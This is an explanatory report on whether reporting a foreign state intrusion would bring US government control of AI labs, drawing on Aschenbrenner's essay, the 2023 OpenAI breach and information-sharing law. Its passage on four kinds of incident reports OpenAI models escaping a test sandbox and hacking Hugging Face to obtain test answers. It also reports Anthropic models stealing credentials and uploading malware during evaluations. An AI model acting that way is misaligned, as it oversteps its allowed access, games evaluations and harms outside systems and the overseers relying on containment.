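# Would Reporting a State Intrusion Bring Government Control of AI Labs?

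## What a lab might report, and what it might fear

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and most of the leading labs are in the United States. Many governments treat AI as a matter of national security, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to target these labs. A state intrusion is unauthorized access to a lab's systems, secrets or staff by a foreign government or someone acting for one.

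A lab that discovers an intrusion by a foreign state has to decide whether to report it to a government body, perhaps in confidence. Telling the public is a separate decision. One argument for staying silent is that the lab could lose its independence if it reports. Officials might respond with compulsory security rules, secrecy orders, control over the company's products or even ownership of the company. Some people would welcome that response, though others dread it.

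The situation is plausible because the labs' defences are probably not good enough to keep a determined state out. RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its models. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but stopping a state's hackers takes level 4 or 5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at level 3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in an August risk report, where it put state attackers who use chains of previously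 unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

### What a foreign state would want

An intruder's obvious target is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without some of the developer's safeguards and without any supervision from the developer. For this reason, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, ranks the theft of weights as a more serious worry than a leak of users' chats.

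Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. They may be easier to steal than weights because they are much smaller. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave its network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how labs protect the models they use internally. This cap makes it hard to smuggle out a file as large as a model's weights, but not a method that can be described in a paragraph.

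Customers' data is also valuable to intruders. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that companies give AI providers privileged legal papers, industrial trade secrets, and even classified military information. He also warned that attackers may plant backdoors to control or disrupt a company's operations later. Such lasting access might be worth more than any single theft, since the intruder can take the next model as well.

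By late 2026, AI labs also had undisclosed discoveries that an intruder could steal. On December 2 the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, warned that such discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption in use today. Faisal notes that an adversary who stole them could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it one day.

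### Four kinds of incident

News coverage tends to group four different events as AI security, and only one of them is a break-in at the lab.

In an intrusion, somebody gets into the company itself, and the intruder need not be a state. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began the limited release of its Mythos Preview model, a group of unauthorized users reached the model through access that the company had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code as part of security testing (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). A lab that finds traces of an intruder may not know for some time whether the intruder was a spy, a thief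 or a researcher.

Misuse happens when outsiders use the lab's product for harmful ends. For instance, Chinese military researchers had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. A lab that reports misuse is telling the government about somebody else's conduct, but to report an intrusion it has to admit that it failed to guard something. Its readiness to report misuse is therefore weak evidence that it would report an intrusion.

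Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, sometimes against the provider's terms. It can transfer some of a model's abilities entirely through ordinary accounts, without anyone entering the lab or copying the weights. Tom's Hardware reports 151 million training queries in connection with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

Finally, a lab's own models can cause a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models found an unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, *When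 Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked real systems during tests, stealing login details and uploading malware, after what the company called a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator (Axios, *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). These cases prompted most of the 2026 debate over whether labs should have to report incidents. No foreign government was involved, so they are limited evidence about state intrusions.

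### The four feared outcomes

- **Mandatory security rules:** the law obliges a lab to meet government security requirements, with inspection or penalties.
- **Classified research:** the government declares some of a lab's work secret, and only people with clearance may see it.
- **Forced access or control over release:** officials get into models or decide who may use them, as when a US directive in June 2026 led the company to switch off two models for every customer, an episode that it describes in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.
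- **Nationalization:** the state takes ownership of the company or its assets.

These outcomes vary widely in severity, but even ordinary regulation would be burdensome enough to give a lab reason for caution. Former officials already argue publicly for mandatory rules. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow down the work. RAND likewise warns, in a study of how the government might promote stronger security, that overly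 strict requirements could limit innovation.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

OpenAI is the standard example of a lab that did not report a breach. It suffered one in 2023 and kept it from the public for more than a year. The New York Times broke the story, which The Star republished in full as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of the company's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, so they stole algorithmic secrets but not model weights. The value of those secrets is not publicly known.

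OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times anonymously that the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives took the hacker for a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. The executives therefore saw no threat to national security and did not inform law enforcement.

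Fear of government control is not among the reported reasons. According to the published account, the company did not think it had a state intrusion to report, though the executives may have had motives they did not share with the two sources.

The weak point is the executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual. The published accounts do not explain how they reached it, and "no known ties" does not rule out ties they had not discovered. Kolochenko told Jackson that states back crime groups and mercenaries who target AI companies, and a mercenary could easily pass for a private individual. OpenAI decided the question itself without calling the FBI, which has experience in working out who is behind an attack and might have helped to answer it.

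Some employees worried that China could do what this hacker had done. One of them, the technical program manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner said that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner went on to predict, in 2024, that the US government would end up leading AI development itself.

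Aschenbrenner alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the Times published the details on July 4, 2024. The timing was bad for OpenAI because two days earlier an engineer had shown that its Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed part of the story on the record, telling Jackson that the company had informed its board and employees in 2023 and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

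In *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy used OpenAI's decision not to inform the government as an argument for regulation. It cited the decision as a sign that the company would not own up to its mistakes, and called on Congress to require AI companies by law to disclose breaches promptly.

### The nearest public cases since then

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign government broke in and took its weights or core secrets. That is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a lab might have missed the intruder, reported the theft in confidence, or told nobody.

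The closest case on the public record came through a software supplier. Modern programs depend on hundreds of shared components, and an attacker who tampers with one can reach everyone who installs it. On March 31, 2026, somebody hijacked the account behind Axios, a free code library (unrelated to the news outlet) with more than 100 million downloads a week. For about three hours, the library came with a hidden program that installed a backdoor. Google analysts Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attributed the attack to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea, in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*.

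OpenAI was among those who installed it. An automated process for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the poisoned version, and that process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company told the public ten days later, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). It concluded that the malware had probably failed to get the certificate out, replaced the certificate anyway, and found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property. OpenAI said it had worked with Apple and an outside forensics firm, which it did not name. It did not mention North Korea or a report to any government agency. Readers learned of the North Korean connection from news coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026).

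So state-linked hackers did run code in one of a frontier lab's processes, but they did it through an attack on everyone who used a popular library. Larsen and colleagues describe the group as financially motivated. The incident was very different from an intelligence service setting out to copy a frontier model.

Two other cases from the same spring are easy to confuse with it. In May, malware from a different poisoned library reached two employees' devices at OpenAI and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI disclosed that too, in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), and named no state. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The stolen data included personal and biometric information on the experts Mercor pays, and a person familiar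 with the matter said Mercor had paid a ransom. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* covers the theft alongside the North Korean operation, as part of one wave of attacks, but does not attribute it to North Korea. Google's analysts attribute another set of attacks from those weeks, including one on the AI software tool LiteLLM, to a separate group known as TeamPCP, and connect that campaign with extortion.

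As the Mercor theft illustrates, a lab's suppliers hold some of what a foreign state would want from the lab. A supplier may discover a theft before the lab does and have its own reasons to keep quiet.

### Whether labs actually hold the fear

There is almost no direct evidence. No lab, executive or official seems to have said publicly that fear of government control has kept, or would keep, a company from reporting an intrusion.

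Arnold and Llerena come nearest to expressing this fear. They argue that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information "will be subjected to greater scrutiny" than less cooperative ones. This is a mild form of the fear, since scrutiny falls well short of government control. They are also legal commentators reasoning about incentives, not insiders describing a decision, and they are writing about OpenAI's runaway models rather than a state intrusion.

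The reaction to that incident shows how a disclosure can add to demands for regulation. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that after OpenAI came forward, Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. This was only one congressman's post, and the Trump administration had come into office wanting less AI regulation. Still, a lab's lawyers could reasonably have taken it into account.

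Executives do object in public to government control in general. According to *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Captain Compliance, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the summer of 2026 that a policy delaying American models by even a month could erode the country's lead. But he also wanted the government to see new capabilities early. He evidently thinks officials can be well informed without being in charge, and an executive who thinks so has less reason to hide an intrusion. The same post quotes Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security, who told a security conference that "we're not trying to slow them down". Alm may have heard the worry from labs and wanted to calm it, but that is a guess, and he too was talking about models that had escaped from tests.

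The labs' stated policies, by contrast, favor cooperation with government. OpenAI says in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* that it is working to "partner closely with governments and industry". As of July 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body in certain cases, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would benefit too, from classified threat assessments and the government's expertise.

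Neither these promises nor the disclosures of 2026 really test whether fear of government control would keep a lab from reporting an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed two attacks in which, by its own account, it lost almost nothing. A lab that had lost its best model to China would have far more to explain and to lose. A company that hid an intrusion because it feared regulation would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of testimony is only slight evidence against this motive. The motive remains a plausible guess about incentives, but nobody has yet documented it in an actual decision.

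## The prediction that a discovered intrusion brings the government in

The best-known argument that an intrusion would lead to government control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the employee who warned OpenAI's board after the 2023 breach. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading. One chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", argues that the labs guarded their secrets poorly. Another, "The Project", predicts that the government will take charge of the most advanced AI, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs will probably help bring this about.

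### From espionage to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. He expected AGI (AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people) by about 2027, and superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) by the end of the decade. In his view, a country with superintelligence could invent new weapons and hack its rivals at will. He thought that superintelligence would probably make the whole existing US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

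He expected other governments to notice, and every intelligence service in the world to then make stealing AI its first priority, with billions of dollars and thousands of people assigned to it. He noted that in calmer times hackers and spies had infiltrated an atomic weapons program cut off from outside networks and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. In the short run he worried about algorithmic secrets even more than about weights. A stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would soon be out of date, but the methods labs were inventing in 2024 would go into every later model. He thought those methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

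He thinks private companies could not hold out against this. Russian hackers had recently read the emails of Microsoft's executives. A security expert told him that even after a crash program by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. Much of the argument rests on this estimate, which comes from one unnamed person.

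Aschenbrenner also saw a problem of incentives. If strict security slows research by 10%, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so no lab wants to go first, although the country would be better off if they all adopted it. The government can avoid this problem by imposing the rules on every lab. It also has powers that no company has, such as the threat of prison for people who leak.

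Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of spies in the AI labs is inevitable and "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger" for government action, because every member of Congress and every security official would suddenly have a strong opinion about the labs. He names other possible shocks, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. In his scenario, the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. That effort, which he calls The Project, would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

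In Aschenbrenner's account, an intrusion mainly affects when the government steps in. He thinks it would do so anyway once a lab came close to superintelligence, so a lab that hid an intrusion would at best delay the government. Most of the pressure to step in comes from what AI can do rather than from the theft, so anyone who doubts that the government is bound to step in also has reason to be less sure that an intrusion would make it do so.

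### What the labs would turn into

Aschenbrenner says The Project might be literal nationalization but need not be, and he does not expect the government to seize the labs by force. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would supply trillions of dollars and some oversight. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products based on the technology, much as Boeing went from bombers to airliners. In a podcast interview that same month, which Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) quotes, he said the intelligence agencies would at least have to run the labs' security.

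For the people inside, even the contractor version would be a drastic change. The measures he lists include:

- research only in a SCIF, a guarded room or building for secret work
- security clearances, "extreme" vetting and repeated integrity tests for staff
- constant monitoring of researchers, and less freedom for them to leave
- strict limits on who may know what, and sign-off by several people before anyone runs code
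- data centers with no outside connection, guarded like military bases, including those that serve finished models to users
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency or a similar body to break in

He expected the core team, a few hundred researchers, to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner also argues that labs should tighten security early for their own good. He expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thinks a lab that has to introduce every measure at once will lose far more research time than one that has added them gradually. If he is right, a lab that values its independence has a selfish reason to spend more on security before anything goes wrong.

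### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He says he believes in private enterprise and would almost never want heavy government involvement in an industry, and he admits he is not confident a government project would be competent. But he also wants the labs to lock down at once, thinks an early Project would be better than a late one, and calls the Project the only sane option. It's possible to accept his forecast without his recommendations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for instance, considers a scenario in which the US government develops AGI under its direct control, and proposes seven features to make that less dangerous.

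He often supports his forecast that the government will step in by arguing that it should. Much of the chapter explains why the country would need a government project, but governments regularly fail to do what people think they need to do.

His direct evidence that Washington would act comes from two historical cases. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project started even more slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for research, and an American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began in December 1941.

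These examples show that the government can go from neglect to mobilization very quickly. But it mobilized in both, so they don't show how often a serious warning leads to something much smaller. Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers, are a counterexample. As the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls in a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that the two companies' equipment directly threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later Congress had to pay billions to deal with the problem, but it did not take over the carriers.

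### Testing the trigger: the Gladstone report

In April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the American frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Their company, Gladstone AI, advises on AI and national security. They had spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers, and staff at the leading labs.

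Most of Harris and Harris's evidence is testimony from unnamed sources. A former defense official with long experience of counterintelligence told them that the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. Lab insiders had told them for an earlier report that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together made it possible to copy some of the company's most valuable secrets, and said that the company had left them open for months. That is a serious accusation, but it doesn't show that anyone used the flaws to steal anything. The claim that states have penetrated the labs may well be true, but outsiders have no good way to check it, partly because Harris and Harris blacked out many passages.

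Harris and Harris also heard a prediction very close to Aschenbrenner's from a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. He told them that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down". Harris and Harris explain that he meant only moving the most sensitive research out of the labs, not closing them.

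Legislators have since had many chances to hear the allegation, and nothing public suggests that the government placed any new obligation on the labs because of it. The White House's main AI strategy, released later in 2025, covers cybersecurity and national security assessments among many other subjects. It applies mainly to the government rather than private companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents.

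At a June 2026 hearing, a House committee on China discussed Chinese economic espionage against AI. The witnesses included a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Congress was still receiving warnings a month later, fifteen months after the Gladstone report, when former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

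In September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). But their warning was about distillation, not break-ins. The House report of November 2026 recommends that the government share information about threats, strengthen defenses and penalize illicit extraction. Nineteen months earlier, Harris and Harris had asked for regular sharing of threat intelligence as a first step. The House report also has a classified annex, so Congress may know more than the public does.

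The labs have been hiring people with some of the expertise that Aschenbrenner said only the government had. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment by both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can't jail anyone, but hiring former intelligence staff lets them address part of the problem themselves.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably expected the government to give them a mild punishment, at most, for bad security. He called this a guess and said he had no direct knowledge. Such an expectation would be the opposite of the fear that reporting an intrusion would bring a government takeover.

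### Would a lab's own report be different?

A lab's own report of an intrusion would probably draw a stronger response than Gladstone's allegation did, because an outside allegation is easy to ignore. Aschenbrenner's essay had quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was getting nightly downloads of American AI research, so officials had heard similar claims before Gladstone made them. A lab that reports an intrusion can hand over logs, stolen passwords and a list of what is missing. It is also easier to believe because the admission is against its own interest. An official who receives such a report and does nothing may have to explain that later. Washington's mild response to Gladstone is therefore only weak evidence about how it would respond to a lab that proved its best model was in Beijing.

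In Aschenbrenner's story, the pressure comes from Congress and security officials all learning about the infiltration, but a confidential report to the FBI might reach only a few of them. He predicts the effect of exposure, which can happen without a report, through a leak, an arrest or an intelligence agency's own discovery.

Two confirmed cases give some idea of what happens when there is proof. *Situational Awareness* mentions a Chinese national whom the US government had charged with stealing AI code from Google. According to the indictment, the engineer evaded Google's detection by pasting the code into Apple's notes app and turning the notes into PDF files. Aschenbrenner treats the case as a sign of how easy theft is. When the government confirmed this theft of AI secrets for use in China, it prosecuted the thief, and Google kept its AI business. However, the case involved an insider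 at one company, not a state that had taken the weights of a frontier model.

The other case is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in September 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, say its researchers gained access to many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. If a small private firm could do this, a large intelligence service presumably could too. Yet the government made no visible rush to take over the labs' security after the break-in. Officials may have been less alarmed because they saw the intruders as friendly.

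### His dates so far

Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted came early. He expected officials to start asking about a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2026 or 2027, but a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one in its 2024 report. The commission wanted the program in order to win a race to advanced AI, and recommended it without a spy scandal to prompt it. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". By September 2026, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were everywhere in government rhetoric. Gibbons thinks they are misdirecting policy.

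The frightening demonstrations also came roughly when predicted. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it expected such attacks to become more common (Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*).

The public mood is harder to assess. In polls that Hashim and colleagues collected in September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% wanted to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered to voters.

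The White House did almost the opposite of what the forecast predicted. That same month, the heads of the leading labs asked for slower development and federal legislation. President Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vice President Vance also told them to look inward before asking for regulation.

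Aschenbrenner had imagined a government that insisted on taking responsibility for AI, but the US government was telling the companies to keep it. In October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that labs must take responsibility for their risks, and added that the US would propose to China a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). That proposal is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's story, in which China is the main adversary.

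Still, the administration did intervene in the labs' affairs. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, which Control Plane treats as an early sign of governments seeking control. In June the government issued its directive on Anthropic's models, and Trump said he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). No publicly confirmed state intrusion preceded any of these steps, which suggests that a lab can face government intervention even when it has no intrusion to report.

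By early December 2026 there was no Project. The labs had not merged, and Congress had not voted trillions for a joint effort. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach counted eight of the essay's concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true and eight others that had failed, including the merger, the trillions from Congress and a coalition of democracies. It was too early to call all eight of those wrong, because Aschenbrenner's window for The Project runs to 2028 and he said that the change would come slowly at first and then all at once. So far, though, he has predicted AI much better than he has predicted what the government would do.

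### Does the essay help to create what it predicts?

Some critics in the AI safety community think that reporting a state intrusion would bring government control of AI labs. They draw on securitization, a theory from international relations. It holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing declares it a threat to survival and the people whose agreement matters accept that claim. Governments can then justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

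The critics draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who compared how great powers had handled dangers to all of humanity. He found that governments tended to fail to contain a danger when they saw it mainly as a contest between nations, as with the attempts to put atomic energy under international control. Cooperation on the ozone hole went much better. The critics say that by telling officials the United States must win, Aschenbrenner makes an arms race more likely and a pause or a treaty less likely. They also dislike his tone, which sounds more like recruitment than analysis when he calls The Project inevitable and ends with "See you in the desert, friends".

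His defenders reply that if the claims are true, someone should make them. He also may not have created much of the interest in a national project. Harris and Harris credit him with bringing the idea into the mainstream, which supports the critics. But they also remember that before the essay came out, a researcher took one of them aside during a lab tour and asked them to recommend nationalizing frontier research. So people in the labs were already thinking about it.

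If the essay persuaded people in Washington that Chinese infiltration calls for a government project, its prediction is more likely to come true. But where officials got the idea may not matter much to a lab with an intrusion to report. It matters more that talk of a security contest with China doesn't always lead to government control. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley uses the story of that contest to protect itself from regulation. Trump used it this way when he rejected the labs' call for legislation, saying that only China would be happy and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If officials believe that rules would slow the race, the theft of a model could even make them less willing to impose rules.

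### Are the timelines too short?

Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024) that predicting AGI by 2027 required several leaps of faith. He said that language models could not really reason, that they would run short of good data, and that nobody knew how to stop them making things up. He pointed to ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He worried that false urgency would let leaders justify almost anything, including nationalizing the labs.

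Progress since then has badly weakened the technical part of this criticism. OpenAI's o3 model passed that human average on ARC before the end of 2024. Kannegieter doubted that models could do AI research, because it needs reasoning in new situations, but in September 2026 Anthropic said that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development work, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models still make things up, but they have still become useful researchers and capable hackers. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 looks far more reasonable now than it did to his critics in 2024.

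Kannegieter's political point is stronger. Leaders who believe they have only a year or two will accept measures they would otherwise reject, whether or not they are right. An intrusion discovered in 2027 could get a much harsher response than the same intrusion would have in 2023, because the stolen model would be worth more and officials would feel they had less time.

### Would a government project have spies in it too?

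A government AI project would very likely have spies in it. The Manhattan Project did, and the Soviet Union got valuable information about the bomb from them. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect, and two of his examples of what spies can do involve theft from government programs or infiltration of them.

Harris and Harris are sympathetic to a national project, but they explain in detail how it could go wrong. It would probably need many of the same people and much of the same equipment as the labs. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, a large share of them in China, where the state can put pressure on their relatives. Strict vetting would therefore exclude some of the project's best people. The hardware is also vulnerable. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's supply of a small chip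 that manages servers even when they are switched off, and an attacker who controlled that chip would be well placed inside a data center.

Aschenbrenner's argument can survive this, because it only requires the government to keep spies out better than the labs do. Single-digit odds of theft would be far better than near certainty. But the improvement would not come quickly. Harris and Harris know of several teams that have studied whether existing data centers could be made secure enough and have tentatively concluded that they could not. A secure project would need new buildings, and the most important equipment can take years to arrive.

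So officials who had just learned of an intrusion would gain little immediate protection by seizing the lab. They would still need its engineers, and most of the specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some in the government, doubted that the government could manage the daily work well. Harris and Harris suggest that the government let the companies keep building the models, but supervise them and watch security closely. The labs would still lose much of their freedom, but their ownership would not change.

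## Where a report goes and how the government may use it

A lab that reports an intrusion in confidence first tells one office, and most of the offices it might choose can't give it orders. A few laws largely determine how widely the report is then shared and what officials may do with it.

### Who might receive the report

The FBI investigates crimes and foreign spying. It can get search warrants, trace the attackers and help prosecutors charge them, but it can't tell a lab how to run its security. It would probably focus mostly on the intruder. For KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a reporter asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security work at the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had broken into a company's systems and stolen working login details. He expected officials to name the hacking group and eventually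 to respond with "an indictment or sanctions".

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, mainly helps victims. It collects reports, looks for links between incidents and warns others who are likely to be attacked. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to it, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA encourages companies to report voluntarily and can protect what they submit from public disclosure. It may be able to help less than it once did. Michael Daniel, who runs an association of companies that share information about cyber threats, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and blamed cuts to federal staff and funding.

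The National Security Agency spies on foreign hackers, so it may be able to tell a lab who was in its network and what else they have done. The agency has no general power to give orders to private companies, but it belongs to the Department of Defense, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the labs. Its staff are well placed to judge how much a stolen model would help an adversary. The center is not a regulator, but Commerce also runs export controls, the authority used for the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

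State authorities receive the reports that state AI laws require. They can enforce those laws, but they have little say over national security.

A lab can also warn its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed an agreement by July 2025 to share information about threats, including unauthorized access to frontier models. The institute also lists pledges to notify governments, but these are less relevant to a break-in. Anthropic's pledge applied when a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information when a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

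### How far the information travels

The choice of recipient matters less than it might seem, because of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed it so that companies would tell the government and each other about attacks without worrying so much about the legal consequences. (It has the same initials as the agency, and one senator has accused another of confusing the two.)

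The act lets a company share information about a threat with any federal body. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* then names seven "appropriate Federal entities" that should get it:

- the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

If a company reports through the official portal, which Homeland Security runs, all seven receive the information automatically. If the company reports to another office, the government's procedures must ensure that all seven receive the information "as quickly as operationally practicable", and it may also go to other federal bodies. The president may set up a second portal, but the U.S. Code forbids putting it in the Defense Department or the National Security Agency, even though the Defense Department is one of the seven recipients.

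So a lab can't rely on the act to keep what it tells CISA from reaching Commerce or the Pentagon. Much of the information shared through this system is routine technical data. A list of suspicious internet addresses is unlikely to alarm a cabinet secretary, but a description of what the intruder stole might.

A lab has more control over information it shares with other companies. A company that receives information under the act must follow any lawful limits the sender sets on how it is used, so a lab could warn its competitors on the condition that they keep the warning to themselves.

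### What counts as protected sharing

The act protects only two kinds of information. A "defensive measure" detects or blocks a threat, as a firewall rule does. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, including the method of attack, the flaw that let the attacker in and the harm done. Under the U.S. Code, an account of the harm may include "a description of the information exfiltrated".

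In one example from the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), an engineering company that has suffered an intrusion may describe the types of engineering files that seem to have been taken, to warn companies with similar assets. A lab could presumably describe stolen training code or research notes in the same way. But the whole hard drive of a hacked computer would probably fall outside the act because most of its contents would be unrelated to the threat, so the lab would have to extract the relevant parts.

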